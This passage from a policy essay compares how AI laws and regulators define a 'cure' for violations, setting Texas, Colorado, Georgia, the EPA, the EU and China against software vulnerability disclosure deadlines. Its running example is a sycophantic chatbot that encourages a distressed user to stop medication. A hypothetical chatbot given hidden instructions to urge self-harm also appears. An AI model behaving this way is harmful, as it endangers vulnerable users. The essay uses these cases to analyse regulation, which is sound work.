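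In the model, a company also has only one way to comply, at a cost of C. In the chatbot example, it can instead satisfy the agency by blocking one phrasing, which is far cheaper than retraining. Warnings could then keep the agency in control of every case it has on record while leaving most of the defective AI models unchanged.

### What the records from Norway show

Many economists had concluded from Harrington's work that companies obey environmental rules even when inspections are rare and fines rarer. Nyborg and Telle checked this against Norwegian records from 1992 to 2002 in *A dissolving paradox*, published in 2006 as *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*. At first sight, the records supported the belief. Companies that had to file annual environmental reports were inspected every 27 months on average, and the riskiest group every 15 months. Criminal penalties were rare,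 and so were serious violations.

Nyborg and Telle found a different pattern when they separated minor violations from serious ones. Companies often committed minor violations, which the agency treated leniently, but rarely committed serious ones, which carried a credible threat of harsh punishment. Two earlier studies of lenient enforcement had also found high violation rates, often well over 50%. These findings are evidence against relying on warnings alone, though serious violations may also be rare for other reasons, such as the damage they do to a company's own plant or reputation.

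Evidence on warnings in general is thin. The legal scholar Delcianna Winders described published data on their effectiveness as "virtually non-existent", in an abstract that appears in Public Citizen's *Do administrative agency warnings encourage compliance with the law?*

Compliance is also an imperfect measure of whether a company has removed the cause. Norwegian inspectors look mainly at routines, such as equipment maintenance and self-audits, because these are easier to check than emissions. Telle, in *The threat of regulatory environmental inspection*, warns that this emphasis might reduce violations while emissions stay the same or rise. An AI developer could adopt every testing policy that an attorney general asks for and still have a model that agrees too readily. Inspectors value good routines because they make defects easier to find, but the developer still has to act on what the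 tests reveal.

### Companies that report themselves

The EPA's Audit Policy offers better evidence on whether leniency makes companies more open. It reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) examined which facilities used the policy. Leniency and regulatory pressure both encouraged disclosure. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed, and if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them.

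*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators also shifted inspections away from these facilities, and the improvement suggests they were right to do so. Environmental performance is a useful measure because a company cannot improve it with paperwork. However, the companies had volunteered, and a company that looks for its own violations may already be more inclined to fix causes than one that waits for a notice.

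A third study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), is less encouraging for cure windows. Short and Toffel used records of US facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which kept their promises to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when they were under heavy surveillance, and when they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to keep them.

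A company that sends the Texas attorney general a statement of cure, with assurances about its internal policies, is responding to an explicit threat. If the pattern holds for AI, these assurances deserve less trust than voluntary ones, and the attorney general would need to keep watching the company after closing the case.

The self-disclosure studies give more support to another part of the Texas act than to its cure window. A company can avoid liability for a violation it discovers through feedback or its own testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*. A violation it finds in an internal review qualifies only if the company substantially complies with a recognized framework for managing AI risks. This defense rewards a developer for looking for defects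 before it receives a notice, whereas the cure window requires no action until then.

### What companies fix when they are sued

Whether a cure window makes fixes broader or narrower depends on what companies would have fixed if the attorney general had sued them at once. Without that comparison, a high cure rate is little evidence of either effect. For example, Goldberg and Hansen cite the California attorney general's report that 75% of notices under the state's privacy law brought companies into compliance.

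Their evidence against private suits is mostly about money. An Illinois law requires companies to make disclosures before collecting biometric data such as fingerprints. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that people could sue without showing any harm. Cases rose from 9 in the year before the ruling to 134 in the year after, and then to more than 200. Goldberg and Hansen cite a study of these class actions that found average payouts of $506 per plaintiff and $11.5 million for the lawyers.

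The contrast is less striking than it looks, because it compares one person's share with what seems to be the lawyers' fee for a whole case. If the lawyers took a third of a settlement, a fee of $11.5 million would leave $23 million for the plaintiffs, enough to pay $506 each to about 45,000 people. The figures also do not show whether the companies changed how they collected fingerprints. Goldberg and Hansen also cite a woman who filed more than 600 disability suits against hotels over their websites. They treat the suits as an abuse and do not report how many of the hotels then made their websites accessible.

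Goldberg and Hansen's argument is stronger for class actions that lawyers file after a company has already repaired a defect or recalled a product, because such a suit costs the company money without leading to any further repairs.

Some suits do precede large changes. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under the Illinois law over its face recognition software. In November 2021, months after a judge approved the settlement, the company announced a change that reached well beyond Illinois: it would shut the system down and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. Facebook attributed the decision to public concern and unclear regulation, so the suit may have been only part of the reason, and one famous case does not show what companies usually do.

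Lawsuits can also produce narrow fixes. In the disability example, the restaurant owner could have ended a suit over the step by building only the ramp.

Objections to private suits also don't by themselves justify cure windows. A legislature can reserve enforcement for the attorney general, as Goldberg and Hansen want, and still let the attorney general sue without waiting. That arrangement would address most of their objections to profit-seeking lawyers. Only their points about investigation, clarification and good faith bear on whether a company should have time to cure.

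Texas is now testing what a state can obtain by suing. In October 2026 its attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued OpenAI over alleged harms that included encouraging vulnerable people toward suicide. Kite (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*, reports that Paxton relied on consumer protection laws, which apparently puts the case outside the AI act's 60-day cure window. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, reports that the state wants a court to make OpenAI block minors from ChatGPT and get a court-appointed evaluator's approval for any new model. The approval requirement would affect the release of every later model, so it is a deeper remedy than retraining the present one.

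The court has not decided the case, and OpenAI might still settle for a payment and modest changes. The suit also gives some reason to doubt that public enforcers are more neutral than private lawyers. Klibanoff notes that private lawyers are representing the state, and that Paxton was running for the US Senate with financial support from Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI.

Even with a long record, suits and notices would be hard to compare, since attorneys general tend to sue over the worst conduct and send letters about the rest. Colorado may eventually offer better evidence, because its right to cure expires in 2030 and researchers could then compare repairs before and after that date under the same act. They would have to account for the three years companies will have had by then to learn the law.

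## The case that the wording decides, and what statutes accept as a cure

A third position is that the effect of a cure window depends on what the law accepts as a cure, who judges it, and whether a variant of the reported case brings a penalty or a renewed window. Critics and supporters both tend to argue as if every window worked the same way. The worked example gives the third position some support, because with the same 60 days, the developer retrained its model under one rule for variants and left it unchanged under another.

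The position comes up mostly in complaints about drafting. Susan Grant objected that Washington's privacy bill did not define "cure", and the US Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado to define "repeated" violations. Such definitions can decide how much of a system a company has to repair.

If the violation is the chatbot's one answer encouraging a distressed user to stop their medication, the developer can cure it by blocking the phrasing. If the violation is the lack of a working safeguard for people in distress, the developer needs at least the topic filter. If the developer must also prevent a recurrence, the required fix depends largely on how similar a later failure must be to count as the same violation.

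### Texas and "the identified violation"

The Texas AI act does not define "cure" in its enforcement provisions. The attorney general may not sue a company that, within 60 days of notice, "cures the identified violation" and sends the required statement. Because the notice names provisions of the act, "the identified violation" could mean the breach of a whole provision, or only the conduct that led to the notice. If it means only the conduct, blocking one phrasing might be enough to cure it.

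The self-harm prohibition itself makes the second reading difficult. A company may not develop or deploy a system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm. The violation lies in the company's aim, and a chatbot's answer is only evidence of it. Suppose a company gave its chatbot hidden instructions to play a character who urges lonely users to hurt themselves. If the company blocked one of the character's lines, it would still be running the chatbot with the forbidden aim. To cure the violation, it would have to delete the instructions or withdraw the character, both of which are broad fixes that would not take long.

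The developer in the running example probably had no such aim, so it has nothing to cure. The Texas act therefore requires a deep repair of a deliberate defect but no repair of one that training produced by accident.

The ban on discrimination has the same limit, since a difference in how a system treats two groups is not enough to prove intent. Representative Capriglione's example of the insurer that wrongly refused 5,000 homeowners fits the enacted text poorly, because a mistaken refusal involves no intent to discriminate and the provision exempts insurers that state insurance law already covers.

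It is also unclear how a company could cure a past intention, since it can't change what it aimed at when it released the product, only what it aims at from now on. The act leaves the court to decide which violations are curable, but gives no test for doing so. A court might call a violation uncurable if someone has already died. The penalty for an uncurable violation is at least six times the penalty for a curable one.

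The company's written statement must also cover "necessary changes to internal policies to reasonably prevent further violation". This condition covers any later violation of the same chapter, including variants of the reported case. But it requires changes only to the company's policies, not to the model, and only those that are "necessary". In the five whys chain, a company might satisfy it by blocking the phrasing at the top and rewriting its release policy at the bottom, without changing the training in between.

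If the company breaches its statement, the penalty is the same as for a curable violation, so a careless promise costs about as much as ignoring the notice would have. A variant doesn't by itself prove a breach, because the company promised only reasonable prevention. The attorney general would have to show that the company had not made the policy changes it described, or that they were inadequate. Otherwise the variant seems to require a new notice and a new cure period, since the act has no exception for repeat offenders.

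The penalty for a continued violation could make a bigger difference. The enacted version kept the daily charge from the committee's bill, so a violation that continues for 100 days costs between $200,000 and $4 million. If a court treats the remaining cause as the violation, a developer has a strong reason to remove it quickly, but if the court treats each harmful answer as a separate violation that ends with the conversation, the daily charge may never apply. The first reading is easy to apply to hidden instructions, because they stay in place until someone deletes them.

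Bayer described the attorney general as deciding whether a cure is good enough. Under the text, the attorney general judges the cure first, but that judgment is probably not final. The text bars a suit against a company that "cures" the violation, so a company whose cure the attorney general rejected could argue in court that the suit should not have gone ahead.

### A defense for finding the problem

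The separate Texas defense for companies that discover their own violations does not require them to repair anything. The discovery can come from feedback by a developer, a deployer or any "other person who believes a violation has occurred". On a literal reading, a company that learned of a violation from a user's email and did nothing would escape liability, with or without a cure window.

A judge might well refuse to read it that way, because the legislature also told courts to construe the act broadly in line with its purposes, one of which is to protect people from foreseeable risks. Still, the defense shows how much a missing condition can matter. Connecticut's 2026 AI act has a similar defense that includes the condition, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation*. To use it, a company must find the violation through red-teaming, cure it within 60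 days, notify the attorney general and follow a federal framework for managing AI risks.

Even Connecticut's version, at least as the law firm summarizes it, leaves open what the company must cure. A red team might find 40 harmful answers with a common cause, and the developer might block all 40. That would be much more than blocking one, but a 41st answer with the same cause would still get through.

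### Colorado and "repeatedly"

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's act on May 14, 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). The act also leaves "cure" undefined, as does the list of definitions in the department's draft rules, published that August.

Most of the act's duties are to inform people. A company that uses software to help decide who gets a job, a home or a loan must tell people so. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role, and must let the person correct wrong data and ask for a human review. A company can therefore cure many violations without changing the model.

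Suppose a lender's software turns down an applicant and the lender never sends the explanation. The lender could send that one letter, or it could repair the process that failed to send it and look for other applicants who heard nothing. The act does not specify which of these is the cure. The letter would also miss its deadline, so the attorney general has to decide whether sending it late counts at all.

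An example in the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) shows how an individual remedy can leave the cause in place. A property manager uses software that counts a tenant's past rental violations but has no record that an investigation cleared the tenant of some of them. The software predicts that the tenant won't pay, and the manager decides not to renew the lease. Under the draft, a human reviewer should consider the tenant's evidence, because checking the software would not supply the missing information. The tenant may keep the apartment, but the software will make the same mistake about the next tenant an investigation has cleared.

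Colorado's act does not cover general chatbots that answer questions in ordinary language if nobody markets or intends them for these important decisions and a use policy forbids using them that way. The chatbot in the running example could qualify, in which case its developer would not even need to block the phrasing. A company that met the first condition but had no such policy could apparently exempt its chatbot by writing one.

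Colorado's exception for repeat offenders makes its law stricter than Texas's for the companies it covers. The exception applies to a company that "repeatedly violated this part 17" (the part of the state code that contains the act), and it does not require the violations to share a cause. The attorney general could count a missing explanation in March and a missing human review in June as repeated violations without investigating whether one defect produced both. This avoids much of the difficulty of proving that a later failure is a variant of an earlier one.

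It is less clear whether a cured violation counts toward "repeatedly." If it does, a company gets one cure period and then has good reason to look for related problems. If it doesn't, the company could keep getting new cure periods until the right to cure expires. The exception for knowing violations might fill this gap. A lender that received a notice about missing letters and sent only the one letter would have trouble claiming later that it didn't know its process was broken. But the attorney general must be able to "demonstrate" the knowledge or the repetition, so the burden of proof falls on the state.

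As enacted, Colorado's act requires notice before "any enforcement action" if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible. That seems to include requests for an injunction, although Shook, Hardy & Bacon described the cure window as applying only to civil penalties. If the window does cover injunctions, the threat of an early court order gives companies less reason to make a broad fix than the firm's summary suggests.

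From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many cure periods the office offered, how many companies failed to meet them, and how many violations could not be cured. The reports don't have to describe what companies repaired. The reporting duty is in the same subsection as the cure right, and that subsection expires on January 1, 2030. The act therefore requires only two reports, in 2028 and 2029, and none on the final year of the cure right.

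Developers' own records may be more informative. Developers must keep version numbers and changelogs for three years, and an investigator might learn from these whether a company changed its model or only added a filter.

### Chatbot laws with and without a window

Colorado passed a second AI law in May 2026, the Chatbot Safety Act, which fits the running example much better. From January 2027, companies that offer conversational AI to the public must have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). The summary mentions no right to cure.

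A chatbot company might still try to claim a cure period, but it would probably lose. It could argue that both acts are in part 17 of the same article of the state code, and that the cure provision covers violations of "this part 17". But only a "developer or deployer" is entitled to notice, and the legislature defined both terms around automated decisions. The chatbot act puts its duties on "operators" instead.

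Blocking one phrasing would not satisfy this act. The law refers to evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, which the Colorado Department of Law would define as methods that researchers have tested for sensitivity and specificity, among other things. Sensitivity is the share of real cases a method catches, and specificity is the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. A filter that catches only one phrasing has almost no sensitivity. *Chatbot Laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts five states with such a requirement and concludes that it rules out simple keyword filters in practice.

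For chatbots that talk to minors, the draft rules go further. The department would consider whether the operator tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios, whether they still worked after model updates, and whether the operator promptly dealt with weaknesses. A topic filter might meet all three criteria without correcting the bad advice on savings, which the act doesn't cover.

The draft mentions the underlying cause in only one place. To decide whether a service simulates emotional companionship, the department would ask whether its training "prioritized, promoted, or failed to address sycophantic behavior". Such training is the defect in the running example, but the answer affects only whether certain exemptions apply to the chatbot, so an operator would not cure a violation by fixing the training.

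Another definition in the draft is much weaker. Operators would have to report how long they take to resolve complaints that a minor saw sexual content, but a complaint counts as resolved once the operator has finished reviewing it. An operator could report a short average time without fixing anything.

The Georgia General Assembly's chatbot law, *Senate Bill 540*, lets the attorney general offer 30 days to cure a first violation, but not for knowing misconduct, sexual exploitation of a minor or "self-harm related misconduct". A complaint about the medication advice would probably fall under the last exclusion, so the operator would face a suit at once. If the complaint were about a missing reminder that the chatbot is not human, the operator might get the 30 days.

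This division makes sense if the cure period is meant to teach companies the rules. A missing reminder is easy to fix completely, and one complaint is enough to show what went wrong. The failures that Georgia excludes are more harmful, and some are also harder to trace to a cause. A legislature that wanted thorough repairs might give extra time for those failures, with an interim safeguard. Georgia instead relies on penalties of up to $10,000 per knowing violation, counting each day and each affected user separately. An operator that knowingly left 1,000 users exposed for 30 days would commit 30,000 violations and face a maximum penalty of $300 million.

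Law firms describe Connecticut's cure right differently. Faegre Drinker reports a mandatory cure period until the end of September 2027 and a discretionary one after that. BCLP's *Connecticut's Online Safety Act* describes only a discretionary 60-day cure period, for certain violations involving AI in employment before 2028. If BCLP is right, chatbot operators in the state have no cure period.

Most of the twelve chatbot laws depend on the attorney general for enforcement. Eichen and Leong found that only California, Oregon and Washington let individuals sue. Their survey lists no cure rights, but it leaves out Georgia's cure right, so other states may have them too.

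Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska also cap penalties at $500,000 per operator. At the minimum of $1,000 per violation, an operator reaches the cap after 500 violations and pays nothing for later ones. If retraining costs more than $500,000, those penalties alone would never justify it, even without a cure period.

All twelve laws also put the duty on the company that offers the chatbot to the public, which may not be the company that trained the model. Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska expressly protect the model's developer when another company builds the product. An operator that rents its model usually can't retrain it. It can add a filter, change its instructions to the model or switch suppliers, and only switching might remove a defect in the training. A demand for a broad fix would then go to a company that can't make one, while the developer has no legal duty to act.

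In Congress, the SECURE Data Act, the privacy bill that sixteen state attorneys general opposed, has a 45-day cure period. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would instead let people sue AI developers for harm from defective products.

### A cure for every affected customer

Some older rules require much more than correcting the reported case. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act of 1970 lets customers sue over deceptive sales practices, but section 1782 requires them to give the business 30 days' notice before suing for damages. If a customer sues alone, the business can end the claim for damages by offering that customer an appropriate correction, repair or replacement.

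A claim on behalf of a class of customers is harder to end. The business must show that it made a reasonable effort to identify everyone in the same position, told them they could request a remedy, and has provided it or soon will to those who do. It must also stop the practice, either at once or, if that is impossible or unreasonably expensive, within a reasonable time.

The last condition would suit AI well because a developer could begin the repair within 30 days and finish retraining later without losing its protection.

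But the developer can give every affected customer a remedy without fixing the underlying cause. Suppose it advertised its chatbot to paying subscribers as safe for people in crisis. Under section 1782, the illegal practice is the false advertisement, so the developer could withdraw the advertisement, offer refunds to all subscribers and leave the model as it was. The chatbot would still agree with users who wanted to stop taking medication.

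The 30-day window protects the business from damages, but customers can also ask for an injunction under the same act without waiting.

### Leniency that excludes related violations

Under the EPA's Audit Policy, revised in 2000, a company normally has to disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it and correct it within 60. It must also agree in writing to take steps to prevent a recurrence, which can include better auditing. If the company meets all nine of the policy's conditions, the EPA waives the part of the penalty that reflects how serious the violation was. The EPA reduces that part by 75% if the company meets every condition except finding the violation through a systematic audit or compliance program.

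The policy deals with variants more directly than any of the AI laws. A company cannot use the policy if the same violation, or a "closely related" one, occurred at the same facility within the past three years. A similar five-year limit applies to patterns of violations across several facilities. An earlier violation counts even if the company received leniency for it, a point that Colorado left unresolved.

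In the chatbot example, the developer could get leniency once for the medication advice. If the savings advice appeared a year later, the regulator would have to decide whether the two were closely related. A close relation is easier to argue than a shared defect in training, although companies and regulators could still disagree about it.

The EPA also keeps the right to collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rules. This addresses part of Becerra's complaint, because a company that delayed an expensive repair for two years can lose the financial benefit of the delay.

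A company generally can't use the policy once the agency has found the violation through an inspection or information request. A state couldn't copy that rule into a cure window, because a cure window opens only after notice, but it could copy the policy's rules on recurrence and repeat violations.

### Corrective action in Europe

The European Union's AI Act imposes a duty to correct violations but gives no right to avoid a penalty by correcting them. Under Article 20, if the provider of a high-risk system, such as software for hiring or credit, has reason to think the system breaks the rules, it must immediately bring the system into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. If the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also immediately investigate the causes.

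None of the American texts has that last requirement. A provider subject to it could still investigate badly, or find the cause and choose a filter anyway, but it could not just block the reported answer and stop investigating. A provider can also stop every variant without finding the cause by withdrawing the product, but then whatever good the product did is lost.

Under Article 79, when a national authority finds that a risky system breaks the rules, it gives the company at most 15 working days to correct it. The company must correct all the affected systems it has supplied in the EU, not just the one that led to the finding. Authorities can still impose fines after a correction, but they consider what the company did to reduce the harm.

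Fifteen working days is about three weeks, much shorter than the American windows. A company that can't retrain its model in that time may have to withdraw the product until it can. A general-purpose chatbot would usually fall outside the high-risk category. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, which were originally due to apply from August 2026.

### China's three-month retraining rule

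The Cyberspace Administration of China probably came closest of any regulator to writing a broad fix into law. Its April 2023 draft rules for generative AI required providers to filter forbidden content that they found or that users reported. Within three months, providers also had to use further training or similar methods to prevent the model from generating that content again.

Under this draft, blocking a phrase would have been only the first step. This approach resembles the best plan in the worked example, a quick narrow fix followed by retraining. The draft also allowed about 90 days, 50% longer than Texas or Colorado.

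Even so, retraining can be a narrow fix. A provider could have trained its model on the reported question and a few close rewordings until the forbidden answer disappeared. The draft required the provider to stop that content from coming back, but other failures from the same cause might have continued.

The final rules, in force since August 2023, are looser. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the problem through measures such as further training. It must also report to the authorities. The final rules drop the three-month deadline and the explicit duty to prevent the content from appearing again, and they mention further training only as an example of a corrective measure.

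The new wording gives providers more room to choose a repair that works, which is sensible if three months is too short for some defects and too long for others. But it also makes a provider that relies on a filter harder to fault, because if the topic filter stopped the reported advice, an official could no longer point to a separate deadline for changing the model.

### How far wording can go

These texts partly support the third position. Two laws with the same 60-day cure period can accept very different repairs, often because of a few words about repeat violations or underlying causes. But reading the texts can't show that companies behave differently as a result.

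A demanding definition of cure may also backfire. Suppose a state let a developer cure only by proving that its model no longer agreed too readily with anyone. If no developer could prove that in 60 days, the window would protect nobody. Companies would have little reason to cooperate and might fight the notice instead, which supporters of cure windows want to avoid. Section 1782 is more practical because it accepts reasonable efforts and, in some cases, later completion.

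When a statute leaves "cure" undefined, as those in Texas and Colorado do, the attorney general's habits may matter more than anything in the text. A Colorado attorney general who considers blocking phrases an inadequate fix can say so before closing a case, but a successor with fewer staff might accept the same fix after reading a two-page letter.

Those habits are hard to observe so far. The Colorado act doesn't take effect until January 2027, so nobody can have enforced it yet. The Texas attorney general could have sent notices and accepted cures since January 2026 without outsiders knowing, because the act's enforcement provisions don't require the office to publish either. The suit against OpenAI relied on consumer protection law, so it is unlikely to settle what "cures the identified violation" means.

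The table sets out the main rules. For Texas and Colorado, the entries on repeats follow the most natural reading of the text, but a court might read it differently.

| Rule | Days allowed | Object of the cure | Recurrence condition | Treatment of repeats | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI act | 60 from notice | The identified violation | Policy changes to reasonably prevent further violations | Renewed window | Attorney general, then a court if they disagree |
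| Colorado AI act | 60 from receipt of notice, until 2030 | The violation, if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible | None | No window required | Attorney general |
| Georgia chatbot law | 30, if the attorney general offers them | A first violation, with self-harm and other serious cases excluded | None | No window | Attorney general |
| California section 1782, class claims | 30 from notice | A remedy for all similar customers the business can reasonably find | Stop the practice | No special rule | Court |
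| EPA Audit Policy | 60 from discovery | The violation and any harm it caused | Written agreement to take preventive steps | No leniency for the same or a closely related violation within three years | EPA, relying partly on the company's certification |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | None by right; at most 15 working days after an authority's order | All affected systems | Investigate the causes if the system poses a risk | Fines possible from the first violation | National authority |
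| China, April 2023 draft | Three months for retraining | The forbidden content | Prevent the model from generating it again | No special rule | Regulators |
| China, final rules | None fixed; the provider must act promptly | Illegal content | Correct the problem, for example by further training | No special rule | Regulators, after a report from the provider |

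## What software vendors fix when they are given a deadline

Software companies have worked under repair deadlines for years, and outsiders have often checked the repairs. A researcher finds a vulnerability, reports it privately to the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) and sets a date for publishing the details. Like a developer in a cure period, the vendor can block only the reported attack or repair the code that made it possible.

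Disclosure deadlines differ from cure periods mainly in the sanction. A vendor that misses the deadline pays no fine, but the flaw's details are published and attackers can use them against its customers, which hurts both the customers and the vendor. The vendor also can't close the matter with a letter, because researchers and attackers study a released patch for gaps. Few people would test a chatbot's cure if the notice and the statement of cure stayed private. Software vendors should therefore have more reason to repair the cause than AI developers in a cure period, and their repairs are usually easier to make. If they often make narrow fixes anyway, that suggests AI developers will too.

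### What the 90-day deadline achieved

Google's Project Zero, which started in 2014, normally gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. For more than a decade before that, its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019).

Vendors soon began fixing bugs faster. Google (2015) reported that by February 2015 they had fixed 154 of the team's bugs, 85% of them within 90 days. For bugs filed after October 1, 2014, the share was 95%, but that figure overstates vendors' performance because it leaves out any bug still unfixed in February. By 2019, vendors were meeting the deadline for 97.7% of reports, according to Willis, a member of the team.

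Some vendors work to the deadline. Since February 2015, vendors have been able to ask for 14 extra days if a patch is nearly ready. Of the 1,927 reports Project Zero counted between then and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within the original 90-day deadline and another 238, about one fix in eight, during the extra 14 days. Project Zero published the remaining 60 with no patch available.

Project Zero was judging its own policy and had no comparison group, but the change from "six months or never" is large and hard to explain without the deadline. These percentages measure how quickly vendors released a patch, and they count a report as fixed whether or not the patch removed the underlying cause.

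### An attempt to get thorough fixes

Until 2020, Project Zero published the details of a bug after 90 days or once the vendor had fixed it, whichever came first. If a vendor released a patch on day 20, the details could appear soon afterwards, before many users had installed the patch.

In January 2020 the team began a trial of publishing on day 90 regardless of when the patch came out. Willis explained that vendors had too often been "papering over the cracks", without considering variants or the root cause. He also worried that the team's own emphasis on speed might be making this worse. Under the new rule, a vendor that patched on day 20 had another 70 days to look for the cause, search for variants and get users to update.

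The trial also changed how the team handled incomplete fixes. Before, each researcher decided whether to file one as a new vulnerability or add it to the old report. From 2020, the team always added it to the old report, and the vendor got no new deadline. If the old report was already public, the gap in the fix became public too.

Project Zero stopped granting the equivalent of renewed cure windows, and the worked example also supported a design without renewal. But the vendor's customers bear part of the penalty, because they are running the software when the vulnerability becomes public.

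After a year, Willis (2021) reported that the team "didn't observe a significant shift in patch development timelines". Vendors had not written patches faster to give users more time to update, and they still complained that details came out too early. Willis gave no figures on whether patches had become more thorough, and the unchanged timelines don't show whether they had. Vendors had always had up to 90 days to write a patch. They may have used the days after an early patch to search for variants, or they may have ignored the new rule.

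In 2021 the team adopted a policy it called "90+30". If a vendor patched within 90 days, the team kept the details private for 30 days after the patch. It kept its rule against setting new deadlines for variants. Willis expected to cut the periods to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but the 90-day deadline was still in force in July 2025.

That month the team began announcing each report within about a week of sending it. As Willis described the trial, the announcement names the vendor and product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. It is mainly for companies that build on another vendor's software, such as phone makers that depend on a chip maker's drivers, so that they can prepare for a patch.

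An attorney general could copy this by announcing that a developer has received a notice and when its cure period ends. That would partly address Susan Grant's objection to secret cures.

### A shorter deadline after a failed patch

The security company Trend Micro runs the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to vendors. ZDI normally publishes them after 120 days, down from 180. Gorenc (2022) wrote in *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches* that the shorter limit helped vendors fix bugs sooner.

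In August 2022, ZDI introduced shorter deadlines for bugs that result from a faulty or incomplete patch. A vendor gets 30 days for most critical bugs if ZDI has detected or expects attacks, 60 days for critical and high-severity bugs if the first patch offers some protection, and 90 days for less severe bugs that attackers are unlikely to exploit soon.

Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) said that 10% to 20% of the bugs it was buying came from faulty or incomplete patches (Hurley, 2022). This figure can't be read as the share of all patches that fail, because researchers choose what to sell to ZDI and a new patch shows them where to look. Brian Gorenc, who runs the program, said in TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative seeing an increase in failed patches* that researchers sometimes offer a way around a patch within hours.

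ZDI's rule is a compromise between giving vendors a full new window after a failed patch and giving them none. The shorter deadline makes sense for users, who are exposed to an attack that the failed patch has helped to reveal, but it is less suited to getting a thorough repair. A vendor that misunderstood the cause when it had 120 days may have only 30 to understand it, and the easiest response is to block one more attack path. A regulator that shortened a second cure window would face the same conflict.

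### Two failures at Microsoft

Microsoft's trouble with Internet Explorer's old JavaScript engine began before the failed patch of September 2019 and continued after the attacks of January 2020. Stone traced five related flaws in which the engine lost track of a variable that was still in use. Each patch dealt with only some of the places where this could happen. In the table, a callback is a piece of a web page's own code that the engine runs partway through another operation.

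| When the flaw came to light | Where the engine lost track | What remained after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | One variable, in one kind of callback | Other variables and callbacks |
| September 2019 | A function's list of arguments, during sorting | The same attack still worked |
| November 2019 | The same list, during sorting and one other operation | Arguments that have names of their own |
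| January 2020 | Named arguments, during sorting | Temporary values |
| April 2020 | Temporary values, while combining two objects | Stone describes no later variant |

The same attackers exploited the first four flaws, using the same method each time. A comprehensive patch in 2018 would have forced them to start again with something else. Microsoft could also have switched off the engine, which was obsolete but still enabled by default in Internet Explorer 11. That would have stopped all the variants without anyone having to find them, though some old web pages would presumably have stopped working.

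The case of SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization, took days rather than months. In May 2025, a team from Viettel Cyber Security combined two flaws to take over a SharePoint server at Pwn2Own, ZDI's hacking contest. One flaw let an outsider get past the login, and the other let them run code. Microsoft patched both on July 8.

By July 18 attackers had found a way around the patches. The security firm Eye Security saw large-scale attacks that day and soon found dozens of compromised servers, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft fix targets attacks on SharePoint zero day* (2025). Microsoft published a warning on July 19 and began releasing two new patches, a more complete fix for the login flaw and another for the code-running flaw (Trend Micro, *Proactive Security Insights for SharePoint Attacks (CVE-2025-53770 and CVE-2025-53771)*). Microsoft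 told customers that the new patches had "more robust protections" (Rapid7, *CVE-2025-53770*). It later confirmed to Reuters that its first solution had not worked (Pearson (2025), *Microsoft knew of SharePoint security flaw but failed to effectively patch it*).

Lack of time doesn't explain this failure well. If ZDI's standard 120 days applied, Microsoft had about half the period left when it released the first two patches. It then released better ones within days of the attacks. Perhaps engineers were already working on them, but the attacks had also shown what the first two missed. The bigger problem seems to have been that Microsoft didn't know about those gaps, or hadn't done enough to find them.

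Even the second patches did not undo the harm, because attackers had stolen cryptographic keys from some servers and could use them to get back in after the owner installed the patch. Owners also had to replace the keys.

### How often patches fail

Famous failures are a poor guide to ordinary patches, and one way to estimate how often patches fail is to look at zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before the vendor has a patch. Of the 24 exploited zero-days that defenders detected in 2020, six were closely related to vulnerabilities that were already public, and Stone concluded that better patching might have prevented them. In the first half of 2022, at least nine of 18 were variants of vulnerabilities that vendors had already patched (Stone, 2022). *The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023) puts the count for the whole year at 17 of 41.

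The share rose from 25% in 2020 to 41% in 2022, after Project Zero had stopped giving vendors a new deadline for variants. The rule apparently did not solve the problem across the industry. But there were so few cases that the rise could easily be due to chance, and many of the original bugs were never subject to Project Zero's rules.

Stone's counts also include some cases that did not result from incomplete patches. One of the six cases from 2020 was in Apple's Safari browser, but the earlier report had gone to Microsoft, which used a separate copy of the same decades-old code. Two of the 2022 cases were regressions, in which a later change undid a repair. Developers fixed one of these flaws, in Safari's WebKit engine, in 2013. A change in 2016 reintroduced it, and attackers were using it in 2022.

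Studies that start from patches instead of attacks find much lower rates. In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) collected every open-source vulnerability up to May 2025 that had a link to its patch in the US National Vulnerability Database. Of these 25,113 vulnerabilities, 1,646 had more than one patch. Three researchers read through all 1,646 to find out why.

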